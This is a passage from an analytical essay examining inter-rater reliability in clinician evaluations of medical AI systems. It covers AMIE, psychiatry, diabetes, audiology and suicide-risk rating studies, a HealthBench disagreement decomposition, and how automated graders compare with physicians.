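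So a high kappa could reflect careful, shared judgement or a large majority of favourable verdicts. Readers would need to know how often specialists gave each verdict on each axis to tell which, but the supplement's table lists only the kappas. It would also help to know how often a second specialist agreed when one rated AMIE worse than the doctor.

Even if the specialists agreed closely, they could all share the same bias. The referee who asked for reliability testing also objected to using specialists, because they mostly see patients who really are ill and may expect more tests and diagnoses than a general practitioner would. In the peer review file, the researchers reply that specialists were the toughest available judges of their own fields, that the answer key set the correct diagnosis, and that AMIE and the doctors were held to the same standard, so the choice of specialists favored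 neither.

The last part of this reply is only partly right. Judging both sides by the same standard accounts for strictness, but that standard can still favour one side. AMIE always listed ten possible diagnoses, while the doctors listed 5.36 on average. If specialists value a long list more than general practitioners do, all three specialists would favour AMIE, and their agreement would rise. Only a panel that included general practitioners could test this.

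### Canada, India and a confound

In the preprint, both AMIE and the doctors diagnosed more accurately in the 67 scenarios that actors performed in Canada than in the 82 performed in India, but the differences were not statistically significant. AMIE was more accurate than the doctors in both countries, but its lead was significant only in Canada. This does not show that the lead was really larger there, since similar effects can easily produce one significant result and one non-significant one.

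Suppose that the gap between the countries was real. It could have at least four causes:

- The Indian cases may have been harder.
- The actors in India may have given less useful information.
- The specialists who scored Indian cases may have been stricter.
- AMIE may have handled the Indian consultations worse, although this would not explain the doctors' lower accuracy.

The design cannot separate the first and third explanations because the researchers matched specialists to the region a scenario came from. A Canadian lung specialist, for example, scored Canadian lung cases. The researchers had good reason to do this, since a sensible plan depends on local diseases and available tests. But Canadian and Indian specialists therefore scored different cases, so lower scores from one group could mean either stricter raters or harder cases. The *Nature* version kept the matching, so tripling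 the number of specialists per scenario did not remove the problem. The agreement figures have the same limit because the researchers calculated them separately for each location and specialty before averaging them. They measure agreement among specialists from the same region, not between Indian and Canadian specialists.

The confound has less effect on the comparison between AMIE and the doctors, because the same specialists scored both in every scenario. It would matter there only if specialists in one country had a stronger preference for AMIE's writing style or treatment plans.

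To find out what caused the gap, the researchers had actors at the other laboratory repeat 40 scenarios, 14 from the UK and 26 from India. AMIE performed about the same in both places, and so did the doctors. Tu and colleagues conclude that differences between actors or clinician raters probably did not cause the original gap, and that the scenarios may have differed in difficulty.

The result supports the part about actors but not the part about raters, because no specialist scored the repeated consultations. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model for answering medical questions, checked the diagnoses instead. With the same automated judge for both laboratories, the gap disappeared, as one would expect if either Indian cases were harder or Indian specialists were stricter. Med-PaLM 2 was also an imperfect substitute for the specialists. Cohen's kappa between its verdicts on individual diagnoses and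 their median verdicts was 0.555.

Forty scenarios are also too few to show that accuracy is equivalent in two places. If accuracy were about 80% in each, and the two sets of cases were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be around 18 percentage points. Using the same cases in both places should reduce that margin, but the study could still miss a modest difference. Tu and colleagues are more careful about this in the final version, which says they did not design the study to compare locations.

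A better test would have Indian and Canadian specialists score the same transcripts. Even a few dozen shared cases would give a first estimate of how much the two groups differ in strictness and whether they prefer different kinds of answers.

### The replication that the researchers asked for

In the preprint's discussion, Tu and colleagues call for a larger and more diverse pool of clinicians and lay people, and for replication to examine "inter-observer and inter-participant variability". The same passage appears in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, so they evidently did not think three specialists per scenario had resolved the question of variability.

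They made a start on differences between participants by simulating all 159 scenarios with seven types of patient for the supplement. AMIE's diagnostic accuracy held up with worried and chatty patients, fell moderately with those who exaggerated, took offence or swore, and fell most with those who spoke poor English. The referee who had pressed for more realistic patients made publishing the result for poor English speakers a condition of accepting the paper.

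However, an AI model played all these patients, and another automated judge checked the diagnoses. The experiment shows that AMIE's performance can depend on how a patient communicates, but not how large the effect would be with real people. A model told to speak poor English may leave out different things from someone who is ill and struggling with the language.

Later studies in the series cover different tasks. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a modified AMIE interviews the patient but must not offer a diagnosis or a treatment plan. A licensed professional reviews the case afterwards and decides what to advise. This is probably closer to how a clinic would use such a system, but two reviewers might give different advice after the same interview. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) extends the system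 from diagnosis to managing a disease, with training on simulated conversations that span several visits.

Comparing these studies' scores with those of the first AMIE study would not show how much depends on the raters, because the system and the task changed as well. In the missing experiment, a second panel, with general practitioners and people without medical training, would score the 318 consultations behind the *Nature* paper, which already exist as text. It would not matter that PaLM 2 is obsolete, because the experiment would measure how much the judges differ. Measuring the differences between participants would cost more and take more work, since several people would have to play the same patient with the same version of the chatbot.

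## How far do clinicians agree, and do training and rubrics help?

Google's AMIE study did not report how closely its specialists agreed on the scores themselves. Four studies from 2026 did, and the agreement they found ranged from very poor to good.

Jafari and colleagues, whose negative alpha came up earlier, asked psychiatrists to score chatbot answers to messages about mental health problems. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked diabetes clinicians to score answers to questions about patients' glucose readings. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) asked audiologists (hearing specialists) to score whole consultations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley,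 Belli and colleagues tested VERA-MH, a method for checking how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide.

| Subject | Raters | Items | Raters per item | What they scored | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3 psychiatrists | 360 answers | 3 | Eight factors, 1 to 5 | ICC(2,1) 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Diabetes | 6 diabetes clinicians | 288 answers | 3 | Six qualities, 1 to 5 | ICC for one rater 0.27 |
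| Hearing | 4 audiologists | 116 consultations | 2 | 21-item rubric, mostly averaged into one score | ICC(2,1) 0.57 |
| Suicide risk | 6 mental health clinicians | 90 conversations | 3 | Five dimensions, four labels | Alpha 0.77 |

Much of the difference in agreement comes from what the raters had to decide and how much the items differed, so we can't conclude from this alone that audiologists agree better than psychiatrists, or that the clinicians in the last row had better training.

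### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages of varying severity and directness, and four AI models answered each of them. Before scoring, the three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then scored all 360 answers with the rubric on screen, without knowing which model had written each one.

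The reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores, measured by ICC(2,1), ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised these figures to 0.223 and 0.556, the higher of which is only "fair" on Cicchetti's scale.

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed the psychiatrists and found three different outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so a safe answer could still fail if it was cold enough to make the user close the chat. Psychiatrist C wanted answers to reflect the user's culture and circumstances, and to make clear what an AI could not know. They gave average scores of 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, respectively.

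Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled and that more calibration would not remove it. They also worry that long discussions would make experts conform, so their scores would no longer be independent. The interviews make it plausible that the psychiatrists' outlooks affected their scores. But the psychiatrists explained their scores after giving them, and people can find principles to justify decisions they made partly by habit. Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently.

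The researchers' main example is the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a chatbot explains its limits and when it recommends professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of 360 answers (92%) a 2. In the interview, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

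This is a real difference of opinion, but the rubric made it worse. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". Many chatbot answers contain no disclaimer but avoid diagnosis and recommend seeing a professional, so they fit half of each description. C seems to have scored on the disclaimer and A on the recommendation, and both could reasonably say they were following the rubric. Asking about the disclaimer and the recommendation separately would have shown how much of the gap was due to wording.

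The three psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Their individual scores for these answers were on average about 0.60 points from the mean of the three, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest where the stakes were highest. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Although the gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, each category had only 36 answers. The test also compared one of the highest of ten categories with the lowest, and some gap between them would appear by chance.

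### Did the psychiatrists rank the answers in opposite orders?

Alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. If this means the psychiatrists preferred opposite answers, it is inconsistent with the paper's other figures.

On average, the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries rose and fell together, but only weakly. ICC(2,1) was positive, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.123. In a crossed design like this one, the estimated item variance in its numerator equals the average covariance between pairs of raters, which is positive if raters tend to give their higher scores to the same answers and negative if they tend to give them to different ones.

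Differences in strictness are enough to explain the negative alpha. Psychiatrist A averaged 3.82 on boundaries, B 3.54 and C 2.13, and the variance of these three means is 0.82. By the approximation in the section on coefficients, alpha is negative if the item variance is less than a third of this, or 0.27. Based on the ICC, the item variance is 8.7% of the total, so alpha could only have been positive if the total variance had been above 3.1. The largest possible variance on a five-point scale is about 4, when half the scores are 1 and half are 5, and the psychiatrists' scores were much less spread out than that.

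The size of the alpha fits too. From the published means and counts, the variance of A's scores was about 0.5 and that of C's about 0.2. If the average for the three psychiatrists was 0.4, the total variance was about 1.22 and the item variance about 0.106, which gives

(0.106 − 0.273) / (1.22 − 0.273) = −0.18

This is close to the published −0.203, which was calculated by treating the scores as ordinal. On the same assumptions, ICC(3,1), which ignores differences in how strict the raters are, would be 0.106 / 0.4, or about 0.27. The psychiatrists probably agreed a little about which answers handled boundaries better, but disagreed strongly about whether any answer handled them well enough.

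Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers (96%) that A gave a 4. But C gave almost everything a 2, including 169 of the other 190 answers (89%), so C's scores hardly depended on A's.

The scores are still not safe to use as they are. A developer who required a score of 3 would release nearly all the answers if A rated them and almost none if C did. But a difference in standards can be resolved by deciding which standard applies, and the researchers' figures do not show that psychiatrists hold opposing views about which answers are better.

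The paper's text also contradicts its rubric on the two harm factors. The rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, but the text treats higher scores as more harm. C gave the lowest scores for boundaries and empathy but the highest for severity and likelihood of harm, at 4.73 and 4.78. The text therefore describes C as consistently cautious, finding the answers more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. On the rubric's definition, C saw the least danger and B the most.

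The rubric is more likely to be right, since it was on screen during scoring. All three psychiatrists also averaged about 4 or more for both harm factors. If the rubric were wrong, those scores would mean that they considered most answers from leading chatbots seriously dangerous. If the rubric is right, C was strict about disclaimers and warmth but lenient about harm, so "strict" describes C's scores on those two factors better than it describes C's scoring overall.

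### Low agreement can still produce a clear winner

Guo and colleagues built 12 cases from real glucose traces and invented patient histories. Six senior UK clinicians each answered 24 questions about two of the cases, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 answered all 144. Three clinicians then scored each answer without being told who had written it.

In Guo and colleagues' study, the ICC was 0.272 for one rater and 0.529 for the mean of three. Jafari and colleagues reported 0.269 and 0.525 for all eight factors together, so agreement was about equally poor in the two studies. Guo and colleagues still concluded firmly that the chatbot did better than the clinicians. The chatbot averaged 4.37 and the clinicians 3.58, with an estimated difference of 0.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87).

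The two studies' conclusions can both be right because one concerns individual scores and the other concerns averages. A single clinician's score is a poor measure of an answer's quality, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a model on individual scores or find the dangerous answers. But each side's average is taken over 432 ratings, which cancels out much of the inconsistency.

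The audiology study shows this more directly. An AI audiologist and 17 human audiologists held text consultations with a simulated patient, and in 58 cases both the AI and a human completed the consultation. Four audiologists scored the transcripts after a 60-minute orientation with three practice cases. Two of them scored each consultation, and their agreement on the overall score, measured by ICC(2,1), was 0.57.

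For 115 pairs of consultations, the same rater had scored both the AI and the human on the same case. The AI scored higher in 107 pairs, lower in five and the same in three. Every rater scored the AI higher on average, but its average lead ranged from 0.64 points with one rater to 2.34 with another.

This is expected when the gap between two systems is large. Li and colleagues' figures imply that one rater's score had a typical error of about 0.6 points. The squares of the errors add, so the difference between two such scores has a typical error of about 0.9. The AI's average lead of 1.35 points was one and a half times that, so a single rater should have put the AI ahead roughly nine times in ten. If the lead had been only 0.2 points, the same rater would have put the AI ahead less than 60% of the time.

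The large gap between the AI and the humans also raised the ICC, because Li and colleagues calculated it across all 116 consultations, AI and human together. The 116 average scores had a variance of about 0.75. With a reliability of 0.73 for two raters, about 0.55 of that 0.75 comes from real differences between consultations. The gap accounts for 0.46 of the 0.55 (half of 1.35, squared), which leaves 0.09 for real differences within each group. The error variance for one rater is about 0.40, so without the gap, ICC(2,1) would be around 0.09 / 0.49, or 0.2.

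This estimate is rough, because a small change in the reliability figure could move it to 0.1 or 0.3. But it suggests the audiologists may have been no better than the psychiatrists at telling a good AI response from a mediocre one. The audiologists had an easier task, because half the consultations were much better than the other half. Their overall score also averaged 14 items, which reduces the effect of an odd judgment on any one item.

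Li and colleagues also recalculated the result with each rater removed in turn (a leave-one-rater-out check). The AI's lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points, so it did not depend on any single rater.

The same method showed that a secondary finding was less secure. The AI's lead appeared almost twice as large in Chinese (1.75 points) as in English (0.91). But the rater who favoured the AI most had scored only Chinese consultations. Without that rater, the lead in Chinese fell to about 1.3, which roughly halved the difference between the languages. The rater may have been unusually hard on the human audiologists or noticed things in Chinese that the others missed.

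Removing raters one by one cannot reveal a bias that they all share. In this study, the rubric is the most likely source of such a bias. Li and colleagues had developed the AI by scoring its practice consultations on the same 21 items and turning the feedback into rules for it to follow. Some of these rules match particular items, such as checking that the patient has understood. The human audiologists never saw the rubric. Some of the AI's lead may therefore come from having been developed with the rubric, and all four raters would reward this if they applied the rubric faithfully. The cleanest test would be to have other audiologists compare the same transcripts without the rubric.

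### What changed between the two rounds of VERA-MH

Staff at the mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, in which AI models play users with different levels of suicide risk. Another model then judges each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of AI. Clinicians score the same conversations so the developers can check the automated judge.

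Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) report in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that pairs of clinicians gave the same label only 43% of the time in the first round. Agreement was highest on whether the chatbot noticed risk (48%) and lowest on whether it took appropriate action (36%). Belli and colleagues attribute the low agreement to limited training and labels that were hard to tell apart.

They report 75 rated conversations in this round, but they seem to have counted each clinician's rating of a conversation separately. In their comparison of the judge with the clinicians, 143 pairs of ratings were 43% of the total, so there were about 330 pairs. Three clinicians scoring 75 different conversations on five dimensions would have produced 1,125 pairs. The first round therefore probably covered 25 conversations or fewer.

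In the second round, one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists scored each of 90 new conversations. Alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so it is not directly comparable with the first round's 43%, but the published counts allow a comparison both with and without that correction. All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 second-round judgments and two of the three agreed on 113, so pairs of clinicians agreed 83% of the time before correcting for chance. In the first round, clinicians labelled 46% of the chatbot's behaviour best practice and 7% actively damaging. No matter how the rest was split between the other two labels, chance alone would have produced at least 33% agreement, so a coefficient corrected for chance could not have been much above 0.15.

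The improvement is too large to be a product of the coefficient. Its cause is harder to identify because so much changed at once. *VERA-MH* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a preprint of the second study, gives most of the details.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15 | 6 |
| Selection | None reported | Four counsellors and therapists chosen from six for agreeing best with the psychologists |
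| Training | Limited | Three practice rounds on 40 conversations, with feedback |
| Checks during scoring | None reported | Agreement calculated and feedback given after every 30 conversations |
| Form | Five labels, two of them hard to distinguish | 30 specific questions, mostly yes or no |
| Pairs giving the same label | 43% | 83% |

The new form probably made a large difference. Clinicians had previously chosen a label themselves, but now they answered questions about specific failures, such as not providing crisis resources, and the software assigned the label. A single "yes" to a question about serious harm resulted in the label "high potential for harm", and the form then skipped to the next dimension. If there were no serious failures, the form asked about minor ones, and an AI response with neither counted as best practice.

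This makes each decision easier, but one overlooked failure can move a conversation from the worst label to the best. That may be why disagreements between those two labels were the most common kind, at 27.5% of the total. On an ordinary scale, most disagreements would probably be between neighbouring scores.

Some of the improvement must also come from selection. Dropping the two counsellors or therapists who agreed least with the psychologists would raise agreement even if the training had no effect. Those two may have been careless, or they may have had a different view of what a suicidal person needs. The figure of 0.77 therefore comes from clinicians who had already shown they would apply the rubric as the developers intended, and a new group with the same training might agree less.

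### Five dimensions in one figure

The alphas for the separate dimensions were all lower than 0.77. They were 0.74 for AI boundaries, 0.73 for asking about risk, 0.63 for guiding the user to human help, 0.55 for noticing risk and 0.45 for supportive conversation.

Bentley and colleagues attribute the variation to uneven use of the labels, which is the prevalence problem again. Combining the dimensions also raises the overall figure, because chatbots do better on some than on others. If two raters called every chatbot supportive and said every chatbot failed to ask about risk, their combined alpha would be 1, even though they had not distinguished one conversation from another. The lower figures better indicate how well clinicians can tell which conversations went wrong in a particular way.

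The form's automatic labels, another possible source of inflated agreement, made little difference. If a clinician found no sign of suicide risk, the form labelled the other four dimensions "not relevant", so one agreement could count five times. Bentley and colleagues recalculated alpha without these labels, and also with a version that weights disagreements by how serious they are. The results were between 0.76 and 0.81.

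The automated judge, GPT-4o, used the same questions as the clinicians. When it was added to the clinicians as one more rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it, so its ratings agreed with individual clinicians' ratings about as well as those agreed with each other. Its alpha with the clinicians' consensus was higher, at 0.81, but this doesn't show that it was more reliable than the clinicians, because a consensus of three people is less noisy than any one of them and so is easier to agree with.

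That is a big improvement on the first round, when an earlier judge rated 88% of the chatbots' behaviour as best practice and never used the label "actively damaging". But the four models that the researchers tried as judges matched only 77% to 85% of the clinicians' "high potential for harm" labels, so they still missed between about one in seven and one in four of the most serious failures.

### Can narrower questions buy agreement?

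The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, while the raters in VERA-MH agreed most about them. The two studies used different raters, conversations and coefficients, and they also used different questions. The psychiatrists gave an overall score based on a description that mixed disclaimers with medical advice. The VERA-MH form has separate questions about particular behaviours, including whether the chatbot failed to say it was an AI.

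Psychiatrist A could have given the same answer to that question as Psychiatrist C and still thought the missing reminder was unimportant. The VERA-MH rubric already counts a missing reminder as a minor failure, so raters don't have to judge how much it matters. An alpha of 0.74 shows that clinicians can recognise the failures on the list, but not that they would have chosen the same list. The developers consulted clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, which makes the list more credible, but the rubric's writers still decided what to include.

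I think this is usually a good trade, provided that readers know about it.

People can challenge a written rule, but an average of A's and C's scores hides their disagreement and represents neither opinion. A larger panel would show how common each opinion is, but someone would still have to decide which one the chatbot should follow. OpenAI's HealthBench uses even more specific criteria, which doctors write separately for each conversation.

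The trade-off is worse when researchers drop the questions that raters disagree about. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) started with 11 skills from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a common talking therapy. Two licensed practitioners rated 116 practice dialogues between them, and both scored about 23 (20%) of these. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.23 to 0.72. Huang and colleagues then removed the two skills with the lowest agreement and trained a therapy chatbot using scores for the other nine.

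Discarding two skills raised the average alpha from 0.50 to 0.54 and the median from 0.46 to 0.55, although the raters had not improved. The discarded skills were guided discovery (helping patients reach their own conclusions through questions) and the use of CBT techniques, both of which are central to the therapy. Pacing and setting homework, which are easier to spot in a transcript, had the highest agreement and were kept.

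Leaving out unreliable scores makes sense because a chatbot trained on them would partly learn the raters' inconsistencies. Huang and colleagues also report that the trained chatbot improved on the two skills they had left out. But the cut-off was arbitrary. They dropped CBT techniques, with agreement of 0.35, and kept interpersonal effectiveness, with 0.37, a difference that is meaningless with so few dialogues. Low agreement was a reason to write clearer descriptions of the two skills and score them again before dropping them.

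There is less evidence that training helps on its own. The psychiatrists still disagreed widely after ninety minutes of calibration. The VERA-MH programme was much longer, but it also used a new form and selected raters, so the effect of training can't be separated from those changes. Even after that programme, the same clinicians scoring the same conversations had an alpha of only 0.45 on whether the chatbot was supportive. Uneven labels may explain part of this, but supportiveness is also harder to define as a list of failures.

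To separate the effects, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to short or long training, and to an overall scale or a list of specific questions, without removing those who disagree. Clinicians who used the list could also give an overall safety score at the end. If they agreed on the list but gave very different overall scores, the list would have left out something that mattered to them.

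## Does disagreement come from the rater, the rubric or the case?

The studies of psychiatrists, diabetes clinicians and audiologists each had only three to six raters, so one unusual person could change the result. OpenAI has published a much larger set of physicians' judgements with HealthBench, its 2025 test of how well AI models answer health questions.

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion carries points, which are positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for an error or a risk. An automated grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible, according to *JHealthBench-L*, a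 Japanese adaptation by Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026). An answer that earns 8 of 10 possible points but makes an error worth −4 scores 0.4.

To check the automated grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same yes-or-no decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 "cases", the paper's term for one answer checked against one criterion. The physicians judged the criterion met in 77% of their decisions and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

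These judgements cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share, so they don't show how well physicians agree on the thousands of criteria written for single conversations. The Japanese adaptation suggests that the rate is similar for these criteria. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of judgements about them, although they had been reviewing the criteria's wording in the same sitting.

### Splitting the variance

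Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If a share p of judgements are passes, their variance is p(1 − p), which here is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18. Variance decomposition divides this total between possible sources. Borgohain and Mariathas treat each judgement as a sum:

judgement = overall average + physician's strictness + criterion's difficulty + remainder

A physician with an unusually low pass rate counts as strict, and a criterion with an unusually low pass rate counts as difficult. The remainder is the variation that neither strictness nor difficulty explains.

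| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

A typical physician's pass rate differs from the average by about 7 percentage points, and a typical criterion's by about 17. These figures are the square roots of the variances.

Using the terms from *Noise*, Borgohain and Mariathas equate the physician's 2.4% with level noise and the remainder with pattern noise plus occasion noise. On this reading, more than four-fifths of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing about particular items or judging inconsistently.

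That is too high, because the model has no term for the item. Suppose one answer tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and another tells him to rest. Using the same criterion, two physicians both pass the first answer and fail the second. The physicians agree on both answers, but the model puts the difference between the answers in the remainder, because neither strictness nor the criterion explains it. More standard decompositions, such as the one behind ICC(2,1), include a term for the item.

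### How much of the remainder is disagreement?

The published totals allow a rough check. Two physicians who each passed a random 77% of items would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 of them, or 35.4%. The physicians actually disagreed on 22.5%. For pass/fail scores, dividing the observed disagreement by the chance level gives the share of variance that lies between judgements of the same item:

0.225 / 0.354 = 0.64

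So about 64% of the variance is disagreement among the physicians, and the other 36% is judgement they share. This split is estimated from the totals, and Borgohain and Mariathas don't report it. The estimate assumes that every item had exactly two judges, which is true of 94% of them.

The criterion's difficulty accounts for about 16 points of the shared 36% of the variance, which leaves about a fifth of all the variance for differences between answers that physicians agree on. Strictness accounts for only 2 points of the other 64%. The rest, about three-fifths of all the variance, is disagreement over particular items, including any inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas are right that this disagreement is the largest part, but it makes up only about three-quarters of their remainder.

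The criterion's share is less certain. Adding a term for physicians who are strict about particular criteria split that share in half and left the remainder unchanged, so some of the 16% may reflect physicians reading the same words differently. The 64% doesn't depend on this, because it comes directly from how often physicians disagreed. Refitting the model with a term for each item would give a better estimate, which is possible because every item has at least two judgements.

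### Missing information and borderline answers

In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled 711 of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Some left out information or used ambiguous wording, and a follow-up question could resolve the uncertainty. Others raised questions that medicine has not settled.

| Kind of uncertainty | Items | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
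| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of disagreement with those in the first row. The odds are 0.39 (0.280 / 0.720) when information is missing or ambiguous and 0.15 (0.132 / 0.868) when it is not, which gives a ratio of 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). In a second set of labels, disagreement is also more common where the conversation lacked enough context (35.3%) than where it had enough (25.8%).

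A likely reason is that physicians fill the gaps with their own assumptions. In the headache example, nobody knew what other medicines the woman was taking. A doctor who assumed she took none would be happy with the advice, but one who worried about an interaction would not.

Borgohain and Mariathas calculate that these labels explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, and conclude that most disagreement is structural. But this figure understates the effect, because whether two physicians disagree on a given item is hard to predict even for someone who knows that the chance is exactly 13% or 28%. If disagreement on the items with missing or ambiguous information fell to 13.2%, the overall rate in this group would fall from about 19% to 13%, removing nearly a third of the disagreements.

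It is unknown whether better-written conversations would achieve this. The criteria may differ between the three kinds of conversation, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that, so part of the gap could come from the wording of the criteria. A direct test would add the missing details to some of the conversations and have physicians judge the answers again.

Surprisingly, medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps most of the criteria for these conversations are about whether the answer mentions the uncertainty. Two physicians can agree on that even if they disagree about the treatment.

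Disagreement also depended on the quality of the answer. Physicians mostly agreed about very good and very bad answers and split over those in between. This is partly a result of how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. They used the physicians' own pass rate, which is 50% by definition when two physicians split. A smaller effect remained when they left out the judgement in question. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark on which each group of physicians made 82,500 pass/fail decisions, describes similar borderline answers, which were broadly plausible but left things implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a medicine.

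### What failed to predict disagreement

Medical specialty made little difference to disagreement. The rate was 20.8% for family medicine and 24.1% for emergency medicine, and none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties was statistically significant after correction. Physicians judging within their own specialty did not disagree less either. But the data do not include the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the conversations each physician had judged. On average, the inferred specialty covered only about 42% of what a physician had judged, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of expertise.

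Adding HealthBench's own labels for theme, category and type of criterion barely changed the unexplained remainder. This result is not very informative, because the labels seem to belong to the criteria, and the model already had a term for each criterion. The labels could explain why some criteria are harder than others, but almost nothing else.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disagreement from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a disputed item above an undisputed one, so guessing would score about 0.5. Embeddings scored 0.485, while simple features such as word counts scored 0.58.

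I doubt this shows that the text is uninformative. Each embedding included the criterion, and disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30% for those about asking for context, so a predictor based only on the criterion's topic should have beaten guessing. The method probably failed to use information in the text.

### Why strictness looks so small

The totals imply that disagreement would fall only from 22.5% to about 21.6% if every physician were equally strict. Removing the judgements of the seven most unusual physicians lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. But among the three psychiatrists Jafari and colleagues studied, differences in strictness were large enough to make alpha negative.

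The format probably explains much of this. On a five-point scale, each rater decides what deserves a 3, and a strict rater can mark every answer down. With a pass/fail criterion, strictness changes the verdict only for borderline answers. Automated judges have the same problem on five-point scales. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), their reliability for empathy and helpfulness was 0.73 to 0.91 when only consistency counted, but 0.29 to 0.74 when the scores had to match.

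The number of raters matters too. One psychiatrist with unusual views is a third of a panel of three, but would hardly affect the average spread among 186 physicians.

HealthBench can't show how much of the disagreement comes from physicians' own inconsistency, because no physician judged the same item twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could be 20% to 40% of the remainder, but they base this estimate on pathologists who reread their own slides.

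With two judges per item, a 1–1 split could mean that physicians in general are evenly divided, or that one in ten would dissent and one of them happened to be on the panel. Items that divide physicians evenly need a decision about standards, while items with a rare dissenter may just need another judge.

### Is physician agreement a ceiling for automated judges?

Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI found its automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with both figures between 55% and 75%. These figures seem to be macro F1 scores, the measure OpenAI used for its grader, GPT-4.1, which scored 0.709. They are probably not simple percentages of matching verdicts, because physicians gave the same verdict on 77.5% of items overall, which is above that range.

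Macro F1 averages the agreement on passes and the agreement on fails, each calculated like the agreement on unsafe labels described earlier. The HealthBench totals imply agreement of about 0.85 on passes and 0.51 on fails, which average 0.68. So when one physician fails an answer, a second also fails it only about half the time. An automated judge that matches the physicians' average may still be poor at finding bad answers.

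Disagreement between physicians caps the grader's score, and Borgohain and Mariathas argue that 0.709 is therefore not really a limitation of the model. But the cap is higher than the rate at which physicians agree with each other. Suppose every item has a right verdict and each physician independently reaches it 87% of the time. Two physicians will agree on 0.87² + 0.13², or 77%, of items, but a perfect judge will agree with each of them on 87%. A judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other is about as good as one physician, and could be better.

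How well an automated grader appears to perform also depends on whether researchers compare it with individuals or with a consensus. In the Japanese adaptation, the best automated grader scored a macro F1 of 0.851 against a standard that the researchers had set by resolving disagreements between two physicians. Hisada and colleagues say that the grader exceeds agreement between physicians, whose macro F1 with each other was 0.756. Against the same standard as the grader, though, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, but this comparison favours them because their own verdicts went into the standard. On a small set of the original HealthBench judgements, where no one had resolved the disagreements, automated graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 and physicians 0.728.

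A panel of models may do better on narrower tasks. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), ten models checked whether summaries of medical records contained particular facts. The panel agreed with the majority verdict of seven physicians more closely than a single physician did (kappa of 0.81 versus 0.67), although the confidence intervals overlapped.

Automated judges can also be strict on one task and lenient on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested them on five clinical tasks. Even the best model agreed with physicians as closely as they agreed with each other on only three. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 71% on difficult diagnostic cases where physicians gave 88%, but 82% on emergency cases where they gave 78%, so adding a fixed number of points to its scores would not correct them. Training a smaller model on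 at most a few dozen scored cases per task brought it closer to the physicians, but such a model learns the standards of the panel that scored those cases.

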